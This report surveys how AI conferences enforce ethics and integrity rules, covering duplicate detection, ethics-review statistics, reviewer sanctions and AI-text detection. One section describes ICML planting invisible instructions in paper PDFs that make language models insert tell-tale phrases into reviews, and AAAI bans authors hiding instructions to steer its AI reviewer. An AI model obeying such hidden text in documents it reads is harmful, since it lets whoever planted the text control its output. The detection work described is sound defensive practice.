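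The conference rules also extend the ethics code to nonmembers. The submission instructions for AAAI's 2027 conference, AAAI-27, require all authors and reviewers to honour the Code and allow AAAI to reject a paper if an author has violated it. The violation need not involve the paper, so AAAI could in principle reject good work by a researcher who had recklessly deployed a harmful system elsewhere. There is no sign that it has done so, and the instructions do not specify who would decide whether an author had violated the Code.

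### Penalties at AAAI's conferences

The Council has set up a subcommittee to handle violations that arise during paper review. It can impose penalties ranging from desk rejection (rejection without full review) to multi-year bans from AAAI conferences. The call for papers for AAAI's Main Technical Track gives nine examples of punishable conduct, all of which concern submitting or reviewing papers. They include plagiarism, submitting near-duplicates, hiding instructions in a paper to manipulate AAAI's AI review system, inventing reviewers, arranging reciprocal reviews and coercing reviewers.

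The organisers of AAAI's 2026 conference claimed similar powers. In an email reposted on the forum CSPaper, they wrote that the conference's ethics chairs or AAAI's standing Ethics Committee would investigate violations and impose penalties, with no time limit on when they could act.

AAAI has published one substantial count of penalties. AAAI-26 desk-rejected 141 papers because their authors had submitted the same or very similar work to another venue or more than once to AAAI-26. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers found the duplicates.

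The AAAI-26 organisers compared the conference's papers with one another and with submissions to nine other conferences and reviewing venues. Software first scored the similarity of titles and abstracts for pairs of papers that shared an author. OpenAI's GPT-5 then read the full text of the most similar pairs and rated their overlap from 0 to 5. People made the final decisions, and except for exact duplicates, a rejection required three organisers to agree that a pair broke the rules.

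Among pairs of AAAI-26 submissions with a shared author, human reviewers examined 21 that GPT-5 had given the top score and upheld only 12. GPT-5 did better on pairs involving other venues, where reviewers upheld 39 of 49. It also missed violations, giving a score of only 2 to some pairs that ended in rejection.

The 141 rejected papers were about 0.6% of the 22,423 under review. Of these 141, 105 overlapped with submissions elsewhere, 57 of them at NeurIPS, and 36 overlapped with other AAAI-26 papers. Wagstaff and colleagues think the real number of duplicate submissions was probably in the thousands, though their data more firmly support a number in the hundreds. Within AAAI-26, GPT-5 found serious overlap in 298 pairs with a shared author, involving 545 papers. However, the organisers had GPT-5 read only 100 of the 5,721 most similar pairs of AAAI-26 and NeurIPS papers, so they could have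 missed many more overlaps.

The organisers applied the rule strictly. They sent warnings of possible duplication for 227 papers. Many authors assumed that withdrawing one paper would save the other, and some protested when it did not. A handful of authors lost papers that AAAI had already accepted. AAAI described such rejections as final in its rules, but the organisers adjusted their total after appeals, so they evidently reconsidered some decisions.

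These rejections are enforcement, but the organisers reported only the number of papers, not the number of people involved, and mentioned no bans. An author who submitted several variants of a paper and had one rejected could try again elsewhere within weeks. Wagstaff and colleagues suggested that conferences consider stronger penalties, including bans, letters to institutions, and a ban on any whole institution with a pattern of violations.

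For the 2025 conference, AAAI does not appear to have published any total, although its organisers warned their successors to check for duplicates.

In August 2026, AAAI faced suspected collusion at its next conference. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and software uses the bids to assign papers. AAAI (2026) wrote in a letter that the organisers had received evidence that authors might be agreeing outside the system to bid for one another's papers. It reminded authors that arranging reciprocal reviews could lead to desk rejection or a ban of several years, and said the evidence was being examined under its ethics process. AAAI named nobody and announced no penalties in the letter, and it does not appear to have announced a result since.

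The organisers' immediate response was to change how reviewers were assigned. In the main rounds of assignment, the software would no longer let two authors review each other's papers if both had bid to do so. It would also try to avoid such pairings when they arose by chance, and the program committee would check any that remained for suspicious scores. Proving that a pact existed took ACM and IEEE many months in the ISCA case, but this approach can stop one without proof. However, three authors could still each review the next one's paper in a circle, because no two of them would be reviewing each other.

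### A conference and its trustees

IJCAI's website lists trustees, an executive committee and a secretariat, but has no section for members. IJCAI therefore cannot expel anyone or take away a grade of membership. Its rules apply to people when they submit or review papers.

IJCAI adapted its code of ethics from the 2023 guidelines of CVPR, a computer vision conference. Unlike the AAAI and ACM codes, it mainly concerns papers rather than professional conduct. It asks authors to consider whether their work could directly facilitate injury, harmful surveillance, deception, severe environmental damage or other harms. Authors should discuss any direct potential for harm and propose ways to reduce it.

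The code is enforced through ethics review, which checks a paper for possible harm or improper research practice and is separate from technical review. Reviewers flag a paper, an ethics committee assesses it, and the program chair decides. The chair may reject papers with grave ethical problems but expects to do so only in exceptional cases. In its 2026 call for papers, IJCAI expected that most authors of flagged papers would only have to add a discussion of the problem, which is not a penalty.

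IJCAI justifies its caution by arguing that most papers describe general methods, and that harm often results from many papers together, so it is hard to blame any one of them. This is a good reason not to punish the inventor of a widely used algorithm, but a weaker one when a paper presents a finished application. IJCAI acknowledges in its code that ethical concerns are clearer for such papers.

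The rules on publishing are more specific. Under IJCAI's *Authors' code of conduct*, whoever submits a paper certifies for all the authors that it is original, that no other archival venue is reviewing it and that they have obtained any ethical approvals they need. Copying text word for word without marking it counts as plagiarism, even if the authors cite the source. The only exception is for basic definitions from earlier papers that share an author. The code doesn't list penalties.

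Authors submitting to IJCAI 2026 agreed to the conditions in its call for papers, including a ban on submitting a paper to a journal or another conference while IJCAI was reviewing it. IJCAI may reject the submissions of people who break these conditions or its conflict of interest policy, and may ban them from "a limited number" of future conferences. The clause also covers reviewers, but the call has no list of reviewer offences like AAAI's, and no rules on who decides a case, how long a ban should last or whether anyone can appeal. IJCAI's *Call For Papers (Survey Track)* repeats the clause and limits each author to one survey paper, with desk rejection for any extras.

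IJCAI does not appear to have announced any penalty under these rules. The call does not require it to publish outcomes, so it could have rejected papers or banned people privately.

IJCAI also tries to discourage excessive submissions without having to prove misconduct. In 2026 it limited each author to eight papers and charged $100 per submission, waiving the fee if none of the paper's authors were on another submission. Someone who submitted five versions of one paper would pay $500, which might deter a student but probably not a well-funded laboratory.

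For a body like IJCAI, discipline mostly means refusing papers and turning people away as reviewers or organisers. As the exclusive publisher of its proceedings, it could presumably also withdraw a published paper. A long ban is harder to enforce because organisers change from one conference to the next, so a permanent body, such as the secretariat, would have to keep the names and pass them on.

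Even a well-enforced ban would exclude someone from only a small part of the field. Someone whom IJCAI banned could submit the same paper to AAAI's next conference, and AAAI would have no obvious way to learn of the ban. AAAI's organisers shared evidence about duplicate papers with other conferences in 2025, but they had to negotiate access with each one. In their report they recommended standing agreements and coordinated penalties for the worst offenders.

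## Ethics review at NeurIPS and similar conferences

NeurIPS has run ethics reviews since 2020 and has published figures for several of those years. Like IJCAI, it treats the reviews mainly as advice to authors. It can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but has reported doing so very rarely.

### From checklist to decision

Authors first fill in a checklist that comes with the conference's paper template. It covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" to a question is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors should generally be rewarded for admitting limitations and possible harms. This encourages honesty, but authors who have overlooked a problem can complete the checklist without noticing it.

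Any of the ordinary reviewers can then flag the paper as a possible violation of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, as can the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers. Part of the Code concerns how authors do their research, including fair pay for crowdworkers, consent, privacy and the use of datasets that their creators have withdrawn. The rest concerns harms the research might lead to, such as injury, discrimination, surveillance or fraud. Most of these items are only requests that authors consider a risk or tell readers about it, but a few are prohibitions. For example, NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.

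Flagged papers go to ethics reviewers, volunteers who take up to five papers each. They decide whether the flagged concern is valid, look for other concerns and judge whether the authors have adequately addressed them, according to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). Authors do not have to remove a risk completely.

Authors can read and reply to the ethics reviewers' anonymous comments. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair consider the comments, but the ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. In extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper, but the authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews, so outsiders often can't see what the objections were.

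In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that ethics review is "not a disciplinary or punitive process". When it has rejected papers for gross violations, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Even the most severe outcome of ethics review therefore delays a paper without restricting its authors.

Under the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS may punish violations of the Code by removing violators from the reviewing system, revoking a paper's publication, sharing names with other conferences, informing employers and imposing sanctions at future conferences. It has a hotline for reports and may investigate after a paper is published. The list of penalties refers to the institutions of "the colluding parties" and closely resembles NeurIPS's penalties for collusion, so the organisers may have copied it from there. NeurIPS does not appear to have announced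 any such penalty for harmful research.

### How the rules changed

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers in *AI Ethics Statements*. The average length was 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". NeurIPS allowed this for work with no foreseeable application, and it was most common in theoretical papers. OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that some authors had thought carefully about harm, but that authors had incentives to play it down.

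NeurIPS also piloted ethics review that year. Reviewers could flag a paper, but the conference could not reject it on ethical grounds alone, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues.

In 2021 NeurIPS made rejection possible and replaced the compulsory statement with the checklist. The program chairs explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Once the statement was optional, about a third of accepted papers discussed their work's effects on society. Liu and colleagues read 231 of these discussions and found that 11% proposed a way to reduce harm and 2% had put one into practice.

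NeurIPS released a draft Code of Ethics in 2022 and adopted it in April 2023. In its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, the conference reserved the right to reject papers that "grossly violated" its principles and left those decisions to the area chairs. It also wrote that ethics should "guide, not limit" scientific discovery. NeurIPS continued to present ethics review as help for authors, and by 2024 it was describing the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive.

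### How many papers reviewers flag

The fullest results are from 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, most often over harmful applications or over privacy and security.

In most cases the issues were not serious enough to prevent publication. NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors make specific changes, and eventually published all eight. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds because the authors could not realistically make the required changes before the deadline for final versions, so the decision was not purely a judgement that the work was unacceptable. NeurIPS also rejected one of the 10 flagged papers in a separate track for datasets, partly for ethical reasons.

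| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Share | Published ethics decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | Eight conditional acceptances, one rejection |
| 2022, as reported in 2022 | Not given | 500 | – | Four dataset papers judged severe, final decisions not given |
| 2022, as reported in 2023 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | None |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | None |
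| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | None |
| 2025, main track | 21,575 | Not given | – | None |

NeurIPS has published two different counts of flagged papers for 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) reported 362 and 112 in a table marked as preliminary, and did not explain the change. Removing mistaken flags from the earlier count cannot alone explain it, because the datasets figure rose.

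Many of the papers flagged in 2022 had no apparent ethical issue. Luccioni and colleagues found none in 103 of the 419 main-track papers and 50 of the 81 dataset papers. Of the remaining 31 dataset papers, they judged two to have minor issues, 25 serious and four severe. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for the four severe cases and left the decision to the track's chairs. They made no such recommendation for the 25 papers with serious issues, so even a serious ethical problem usually does not stop publication at NeurIPS.

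Reviewers flagged 11% of dataset papers in 2023, down from 25%, which the chairs took as an encouraging sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. If the 2022 post's count of 81 is right, the drop was from 18%. The chairs had changed the form so that main-track reviewers had to name an area of concern. Main-track flags for discrimination and bias rose from 47 to 122 that year, which could reflect worse papers, more alert reviewers or just a better form.

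NeurIPS (2024) reported 958 flagged papers in its 2024 fact sheet, almost twice as many as the year before, although submissions had risen by only 31%. It did not explain the increase. For 2025, NeurIPS (2025) reported 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of flagged papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) doesn't cover ethics review, though it mentions 11 rejections under a new rule against grossly negligent reviewing. There appears to be no published total of flagged papers for 2026. Since 2022, NeurIPS has reported its ethics reviewers' workload but not the outcomes for the papers they reviewed.

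### How much depends on the reviewer

Whether a paper gets an ethics review depends heavily on which reviewers read it. In 2021, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer, and eight had flags from more than one.

NeurIPS could test this further because it was also running an experiment on the consistency of its decisions, in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers, so they did agree on what was worrying, but only weakly. Of the 42 papers that at least one committee flagged, 39 would have escaped ethics review if they had gone only to the other committee.

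The ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another on about 26% of the papers that two of them assessed. Both saw an ethical issue in about 39%, and neither did in about 35%.

Reviewers mistakenly flagged some papers because they didn't like them, for example because the results were poorly presented. This may help explain why NeurIPS accepted only 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that ethical concerns led to rejections. The form had also listed plagiarism as an ethical issue by mistake, so integrity cases went to the wrong people.

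Reviewers also failed to flag some papers, which the 2021 organisers found late in the process by searching for the names of withdrawn datasets and for terms related to face or voice generation and surveillance. The 2022 organisers ran a similar search. A keyword search applies equally to every author, but it finds only problems the organisers already know to look for.

### Education or punishment

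Bengio and colleagues wrote that the reviews were meant to be "educational, not prohibitive". They assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, even those likely to fail on technical grounds, so that all the authors could learn something. Luccioni and colleagues objected to penalties partly because NeurIPS authors work in countries with different laws and research standards, and many have no access to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks research involving people. Like IJCAI's code, the 2023 guidelines say that harm often builds up over many papers and is hard to blame on any one of them.

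The data on flags strengthen the organisers' case. If a conference banned authors because one reviewer flagged their paper, chance would largely determine who was punished. The threat of a ban might also make authors less candid on the checklist.

There is some evidence that authors listen to ethics reviewers. Liu and colleagues studied the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021. Authors replied to 56 of them, and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. But two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding text, while 6% recommended removing some and 27% recommended steps to reduce harm. NeurIPS did not check whether authors had made the changes unless it had accepted the paper conditionally.

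The strongest evidence for the critics comes from another machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all its submissions and reviews. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, counted 107 papers with ethics flags in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. They then looked for later public versions of flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, and compared 446 of these versions with the original submissions.

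| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures, methods or both | 76 | 17% |

The methods and procedures in question therefore stayed the same in 83% of the papers. In the other 17%, researchers had, for example, removed identifying details, restricted access to data or added safety evaluations. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 review histories in full. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to interviews, but only three agreed. One described peer review as "really about an editorial process", and another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

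The 83% probably overstates how often authors ignored a valid concern. If ICLR's reviewers flag papers by mistake as often as NeurIPS's did in 2021, many of these papers had nothing to fix. Authors who added a paragraph on risks may have done what the reviewer asked. The study also missed authors who gave up a project because of a flag. Even so, ethics review probably doesn't often change the research itself, because authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments by the time anyone flags a paper.

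Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag and how they responded to it. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern, and the new conference would not have to accept the old verdict. They also suggest an ethics check before the main work begins, but do not ask for bans. Disclosure would give authors a reason to keep their promises, though mistaken flags would take up more of their time. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that any extra stage of review could be open to abuse, since it can delay the decision on a paper.

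The proposal would not affect dangerous work that nobody submits to a conference. For submitted work, it addresses the main weakness of NeurIPS's approach, which is that NeurIPS seldom checks whether authors have learned anything.

### The Linux patches

In 2020, a computer security conference accepted a study that had put other people at risk. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, tested whether an attacker could plant security flaws in open-source software, which relies on patches from outside contributors. They sent small patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", that fixed a minor problem while quietly creating a new one.

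The researchers tried this on the developers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without their knowledge or consent. The developers received five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. They rejected the three that contained flaws, though not necessarily because they had noticed them. They accepted the fourth, which was valid, and the fifth was unrelated to the study.

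The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, which its four reviewers' scores placed in the top 5% of submissions. The symposium later admitted that one reviewer had briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern and that the committee had missed it (IEEE S&P, 2021). The committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting because all the reviewers had recommended acceptance.

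When the authors tweeted the paper's abstract in November 2020, a group of outside security professionals and academics wrote to the program chairs. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they argued that the authors appeared to have experimented on the developers. The chairs asked the authors to consult their university's IRB, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research, so the chairs and reviewers kept the paper. The program committee later called this a mistake, because authors should get such a decision before they run an experiment.

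In April 2021 another project by the same research group revived the controversy, and the whole program committee investigated. It found that the authors had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment and that the study did not follow the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of principles for research on information technology. The authors had deceived people, had not told them the truth afterwards and had risked putting bugs into critical software, when they could have learned as much from a test on a simulated project. The committee also checked the technical claims and found the paper's account of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading.

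The chairs planned a vote on retraction, but the two authors withdrew the paper first. The conference then published its criticisms with the authors' names. NeurIPS does not appear to have gone that far in any ethics case. The conference's statement did not mention a ban or a complaint to IEEE under the Code that binds IEEE's members.

This should have been an easy case for ethics review. The experiment itself caused the harm, so the committee did not have to guess how others might use the results, and the authors had documented the patches in detail. The committee still acted only after two rounds of public criticism.

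The conference promised to set up a standing ethics committee for 2022 that could reject papers regardless of technical merit, whereas NeurIPS's ethics reviewers can only advise. Authors and reviewers would each be able to tick a box to flag ethical concerns, and the committee would examine every flagged paper, even if an IRB had approved it.

### A stricter rule at USENIX Security

Another leading security conference, USENIX Security, went further and required every paper for 2025 to include a discussion of ethics. The conference rejected over 20% of papers in the first round of submissions, mainly because they lacked this section, according to Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. The requirement had surprised many authors. USENIX kept the requirement for 2026 and warned that it would desk-reject papers that did not comply.

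This is a far higher rate of rejection than any AI conference has reported for ethical reasons, but these papers were rejected for a missing section. Organisers can check for a heading in seconds, but they may need months to judge whether an experiment harmed anyone, as they did in the Linux case. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the security research community, and several warned that too much regulation would lead researchers merely to comply, for example by having a chatbot write their ethics sections.

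USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) strongly encourages an ethics section in papers for the 2027 conference but no longer requires one. Reviewers will assess the ethics of every submission, and the chairs and program committee may still reject papers on ethical grounds. They expect to focus on papers with new or substantial risks.

### Rules at other AI conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adapted its research ethics rules from the NeurIPS Code. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks, and it lets reviewers flag papers in six categories. Plagiarism, fraud and collusion go straight to the program chairs. The rules set no penalty for a paper that ignores the risks of its own methods. ICML's separate policy on cheating, *Peer-review Ethics*, does include sanctions and rejection.

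ICLR describes its Code of Ethics as principles to guide research and tells readers not to see them as "prescriptive". ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, modelled its code on ICLR's and reserves the right to reject work that violates its code. ICLR probably claims the same right.

Bengio and colleagues noted that CVPR, a computer vision conference, had introduced ethics reviews by 2021. IJCAI adapted CVPR's 2023 guidelines and lets its program chair reject a paper in exceptional cases, so CVPR's chairs can probably do so too. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, belongs to ACM, so its papers are subject to ACM's rules on research with human participants. A breach can lead to rejection, retraction or a ban.

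The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) covers AI systems that work with language. An ethics committee at its main conference can recommend rejecting a paper.

| Conference | Can it reject a paper on ethical grounds? |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Yes, by decision of the program chairs in extreme cases |
| ICML | Its research ethics rules state no such power |
| ICLR | Probably |
| CVPR | Probably, in exceptional cases |
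| ACL | The ethics committee can recommend it |
| FAccT | Yes, at least for breaches of ACM's rules on human participants |
| USENIX Security | Yes, at the discretion of the chairs and program committee |
| IEEE Security and Privacy | Yes, under the rules it announced for 2022 |

In recent years, ACL has published more about the outcomes of its ethics reviews than NeurIPS has. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs wrote that reviewers had flagged 391 papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review. About 20 papers dropped out because they were withdrawn or desk-rejected. The committee found major issues in 27 papers and minor ones in 24, recommended rejecting four and cleared one.

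Authors get reviews from a shared pool before deciding whether to submit a paper to ACL. Of the four papers that the ethics committee wanted to reject, only one was submitted to ACL, which rejected it. Seven papers with major issues were also submitted, and ACL accepted three of them based on the authors' replies and the recommendations of senior area chairs. The ethics chairs could only repeat their concerns in their feedback to the authors. They asked future organisers to include the ethics chairs in the steps after acceptance.

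## How conferences punish cheating in submissions and reviews

The conferences that treat ethics review as advice to authors are much more willing to punish cheating. In 2026, ICML, NeurIPS and ACL each rejected more than 100 papers because an author had broken a rule about writing or reviewing, regardless of the quality of the research.

### The NeurIPS integrity policy

NeurIPS issued its policy on cheating, *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews*, on 19 September 2024. The policy defines collusion as any agreement or understanding between two or more people to artificially raise or lower a submission's ratings, or otherwise help or harm its chances, out of self-interest, personal loyalty or mutual gain. If someone worked on a paper but stayed off the author list to avoid detection, NeurIPS can treat them as an author.

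Organisers who see only their own records can easily miss collusion, because a researcher might help a friend at NeurIPS and have the favour returned at ICML six months later. The policy lets NeurIPS compare records with "sister organizations", including ICML, ICLR and OpenReview, the website these conferences use to collect papers and reviews. The records include authors' and reviewers' names and employers, the scores, and the length and timing of each review. A partner may read them on a secure server and run software on them, but may not copy them. NeurIPS may also use records from before 2024, and everyone who submits or reviews gives up some privacy. The policy does not require the other organisations to take part.

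The program chairs, or people they appoint, investigate. If the chairs find a violation, they recommend a sanction to the board of directors, which can accept it or choose a heavier or lighter one by majority vote. The accused can appeal to the Ethics and Grievance Committee before the sanction takes effect. The possible sanctions are:

- a warning or counselling
- expulsion from a conference without a refund
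- suspension from attending, submitting or reviewing, for a set number of conferences, indefinitely or permanently
- a report to the offender's employer, university or funders, or to the police
- a required apology or mediation

Unlike ACM, NeurIPS has no scale that matches offences to penalties.

The 2026 handbook describes a faster procedure. For both collusion and plagiarism, NeurIPS notifies the accused and considers their reply, but the program chairs' decision is final, "given the short time window to act". The penalties match those for violating the Code of Ethics, except that the chairs reject all the offender's papers under consideration instead of revoking a publication. NeurIPS does not explain how this fits with the board's vote and the right of appeal. The chairs can probably reject papers at once and leave longer suspensions to the board. Both the 2024 policy and the handbook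 allow letters to employers, so an accused researcher cannot tell whether an appeal would come before the letter.

NeurIPS acknowledges that a few reviewers have bid deceptively for papers in past years. It does not appear to have published how many people it has punished for collusion.

### Rejecting reviewers' own papers

Most reviewers are also authors, so organisers can punish bad reviewing by rejecting the reviewer's own papers. In 2025 CVPR's program chairs could do this to any reviewer whom an area chair had flagged as "highly irresponsible". They rejected 19 papers that they would otherwise have accepted, according to a CSPaper forum report of their announcement.

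The threat may have worked. Voxel51's *Opening Remarks from CVPR 2025* (2025), a computer vision company's account of the conference, reports that the share of reviews below expectations fell from 9% to 6%. But CVPR also tripled the share of reviewers it honoured as outstanding, which may have contributed to the drop.

The penalty also falls on co-authors who did nothing wrong. This problem arose in 2025 when EMNLP, a conference on language processing, rejected 82 papers under a similar rule. EMNLP said it had seriously considered letting papers with innocent co-authors go ahead, but had decided with ACL's Publication Ethics Committee that this would break ACL's authorship guidelines. It also conceded that its wording had been unclear. It had told authors that offenders could not "commit their work" to the conference, but not that it would desk-reject their papers.

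For 2026, CVPR extended the penalty to reviewers who miss the deadline, and promised to warn those reviewers' co-authors first. It also banned language models from every part of reviewing. Its program chairs planned to share each reviewer's OpenReview identity with the chairs of related conferences, along with statistics on the quality and punctuality of their reviews. Those chairs could then see a reviewer's poor record even if no one had formally found misconduct.

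### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML applied the same idea on a much larger scale. For 2026, Policy A barred reviewers from using language models, and Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish a review. ICML put reviewers under Policy A only if they had chosen it or had said that either policy was acceptable. ICML also required authors to nominate one qualified "reciprocal reviewer" per paper, so most research teams had someone reviewing for the conference.

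Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers caught people who broke Policy A:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They placed an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for each paper's two phrases.
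4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was merely pointing it out.

The search found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had matched. It then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, whose reciprocal reviewers were among the offenders. These reviewers numbered 398. The other 108 offenders were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they had no papers rejected this way. ICML had reserved the right to reject every paper an offender had written, but appears to have used only part of that power.

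False accusations are very unlikely. The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases is less than one in ten billion, and Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review in the whole conference at 0.0001.

The method is much more likely to have missed offenders. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, but a reviewer could avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewriting the model's text. The method was also public knowledge for almost all of the review period. The 506 reviewers are probably the careless ones, who gave a model the PDF and copied its answer.

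ICML needed to establish only that reviewers had used a language model after agreeing not to. It did not judge the quality of their reviews or their intentions. This made the cases easy to decide, but a reviewer who had used a chatbot to tidy a thoughtful review could lose a paper, as could one who had not read the submission. The announcement mentions no appeal, though some reviewers wrote to the organisers to admit what they had done.

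The penalty is harder to defend when it falls on co-authors. ICML's organisers have a better argument for collective responsibility than CVPR's, because each ICML team chose its own reciprocal reviewer. But a doctoral student on a professor's paper may have had little say in that choice.

### AI-written position papers

NeurIPS relied on weaker evidence in June 2026. Its position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field rather than new experiments, required authors that year to write their papers substantially themselves. They could use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and had to declare how they had used it.

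According to NeurIPS (2026), the track's chairs checked its 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram estimates the probability that each passage of a paper contains AI-generated text, and the paper's score is the percentage of passages it flags. At the usual passage length of 250 to 350 words, 273 papers (28.2%) scored 100%.

The chairs found this surprisingly high, so they tested the detector on 159 papers from FAccT's 2022 conference, which came before ChatGPT. None scored as high as 50%. Jessica (2026) notes in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, that Pangram's false positive rate is about 1 in 10,000 in the company's own audits. Pangram therefore seems unlikely to mistake ordinary human prose for AI-generated text.

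It was harder to show that AI use had gone beyond copy-editing. The chairs took ten 100-word passages and had a language model alter them in various ways, from correcting the spelling to writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permitted ones, nor any passage in which AI had written 20% or less of the text. Ten passages are too few to measure a low error rate, since even a detector that was wrong a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes in ten tries.

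To allow for this, the chairs chose a more lenient setting that used passages of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Only seven of ten test papers written by ChatGPT reached 90% at this setting, so the chairs accepted that they would miss some offenders. They then combined the scores with other evidence.

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Papers | Result |
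|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected without appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another rejected paper | 79 | Rejected without appeal |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected without appeal |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved compliance by 15 June |

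NeurIPS rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright and put another 123 (12.7%) at risk. It said the outright rejections could not be appealed "under standard circumstances", which leaves some room for exceptions.

The second and third groups raise the most doubt. A paper scoring 85% could lose its appeal because one of its authors had another paper rejected, even if the other authors weren't involved in that paper. The third group probably contains people who lied about using AI. It would also contain anyone who truthfully denied using AI but was misjudged by the detector, and they had the strongest claim to a hearing.

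Authors in the last group had to produce an online version history showing that they had developed the substance before using AI, that the AI edits had added no new substance, and that people had checked the result. NeurIPS argued that reviewers should not have to tell responsible AI users from irresponsible ones. An honest author who kept no drafts could still lose a paper, and the requirement was harsh on anyone who learned of it only after submitting. There appears to be no published count of how many of the 123 succeeded.

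ICLR used similar software more cautiously. It ran two detectors on all its 2026 reviews, but told area chairs only about reviews that both detectors marked as entirely AI-generated. It asked the chairs to treat this as one sign of low quality. In November 2025 ICLR had promised to reject papers for undisclosed heavy use of AI only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference.

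### Invented references and hidden instructions

References invented by a chatbot are better evidence than a detector's score because anyone can check whether the cited paper exists. But organisers found that they could not leave this checking to software.

ICLR (2026) used software to check the references in submissions to its 2026 conference against bibliographic databases and web search results. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and the program chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each suspect paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a reference confirmed to be invented and let authors appeal.

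ICLR desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) for violating its rules on procedure and content. It did not report how many of these had invented references. In November it had promised to update the community on rejected papers and irresponsible reviewers "in a transparent manner", and warned that reviewers who wrote very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected. In March it reported only that it would remove repeat offenders from the reviewer pool.

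ACL acted later in the process, with worse consequences for authors. While checking the final versions of papers for its 2026 conference, it found over 100 that cited non-existent work. ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026) records that the organisers found candidates with a tool called WisPaper and that senior members of the program committee confirmed each one. ACL then rejected the papers, which it had already accepted. ACL (2026) acknowledged that some authors might have made travel plans, and later added that the papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process. The program chairs recommended that future organisers also check references at submission.

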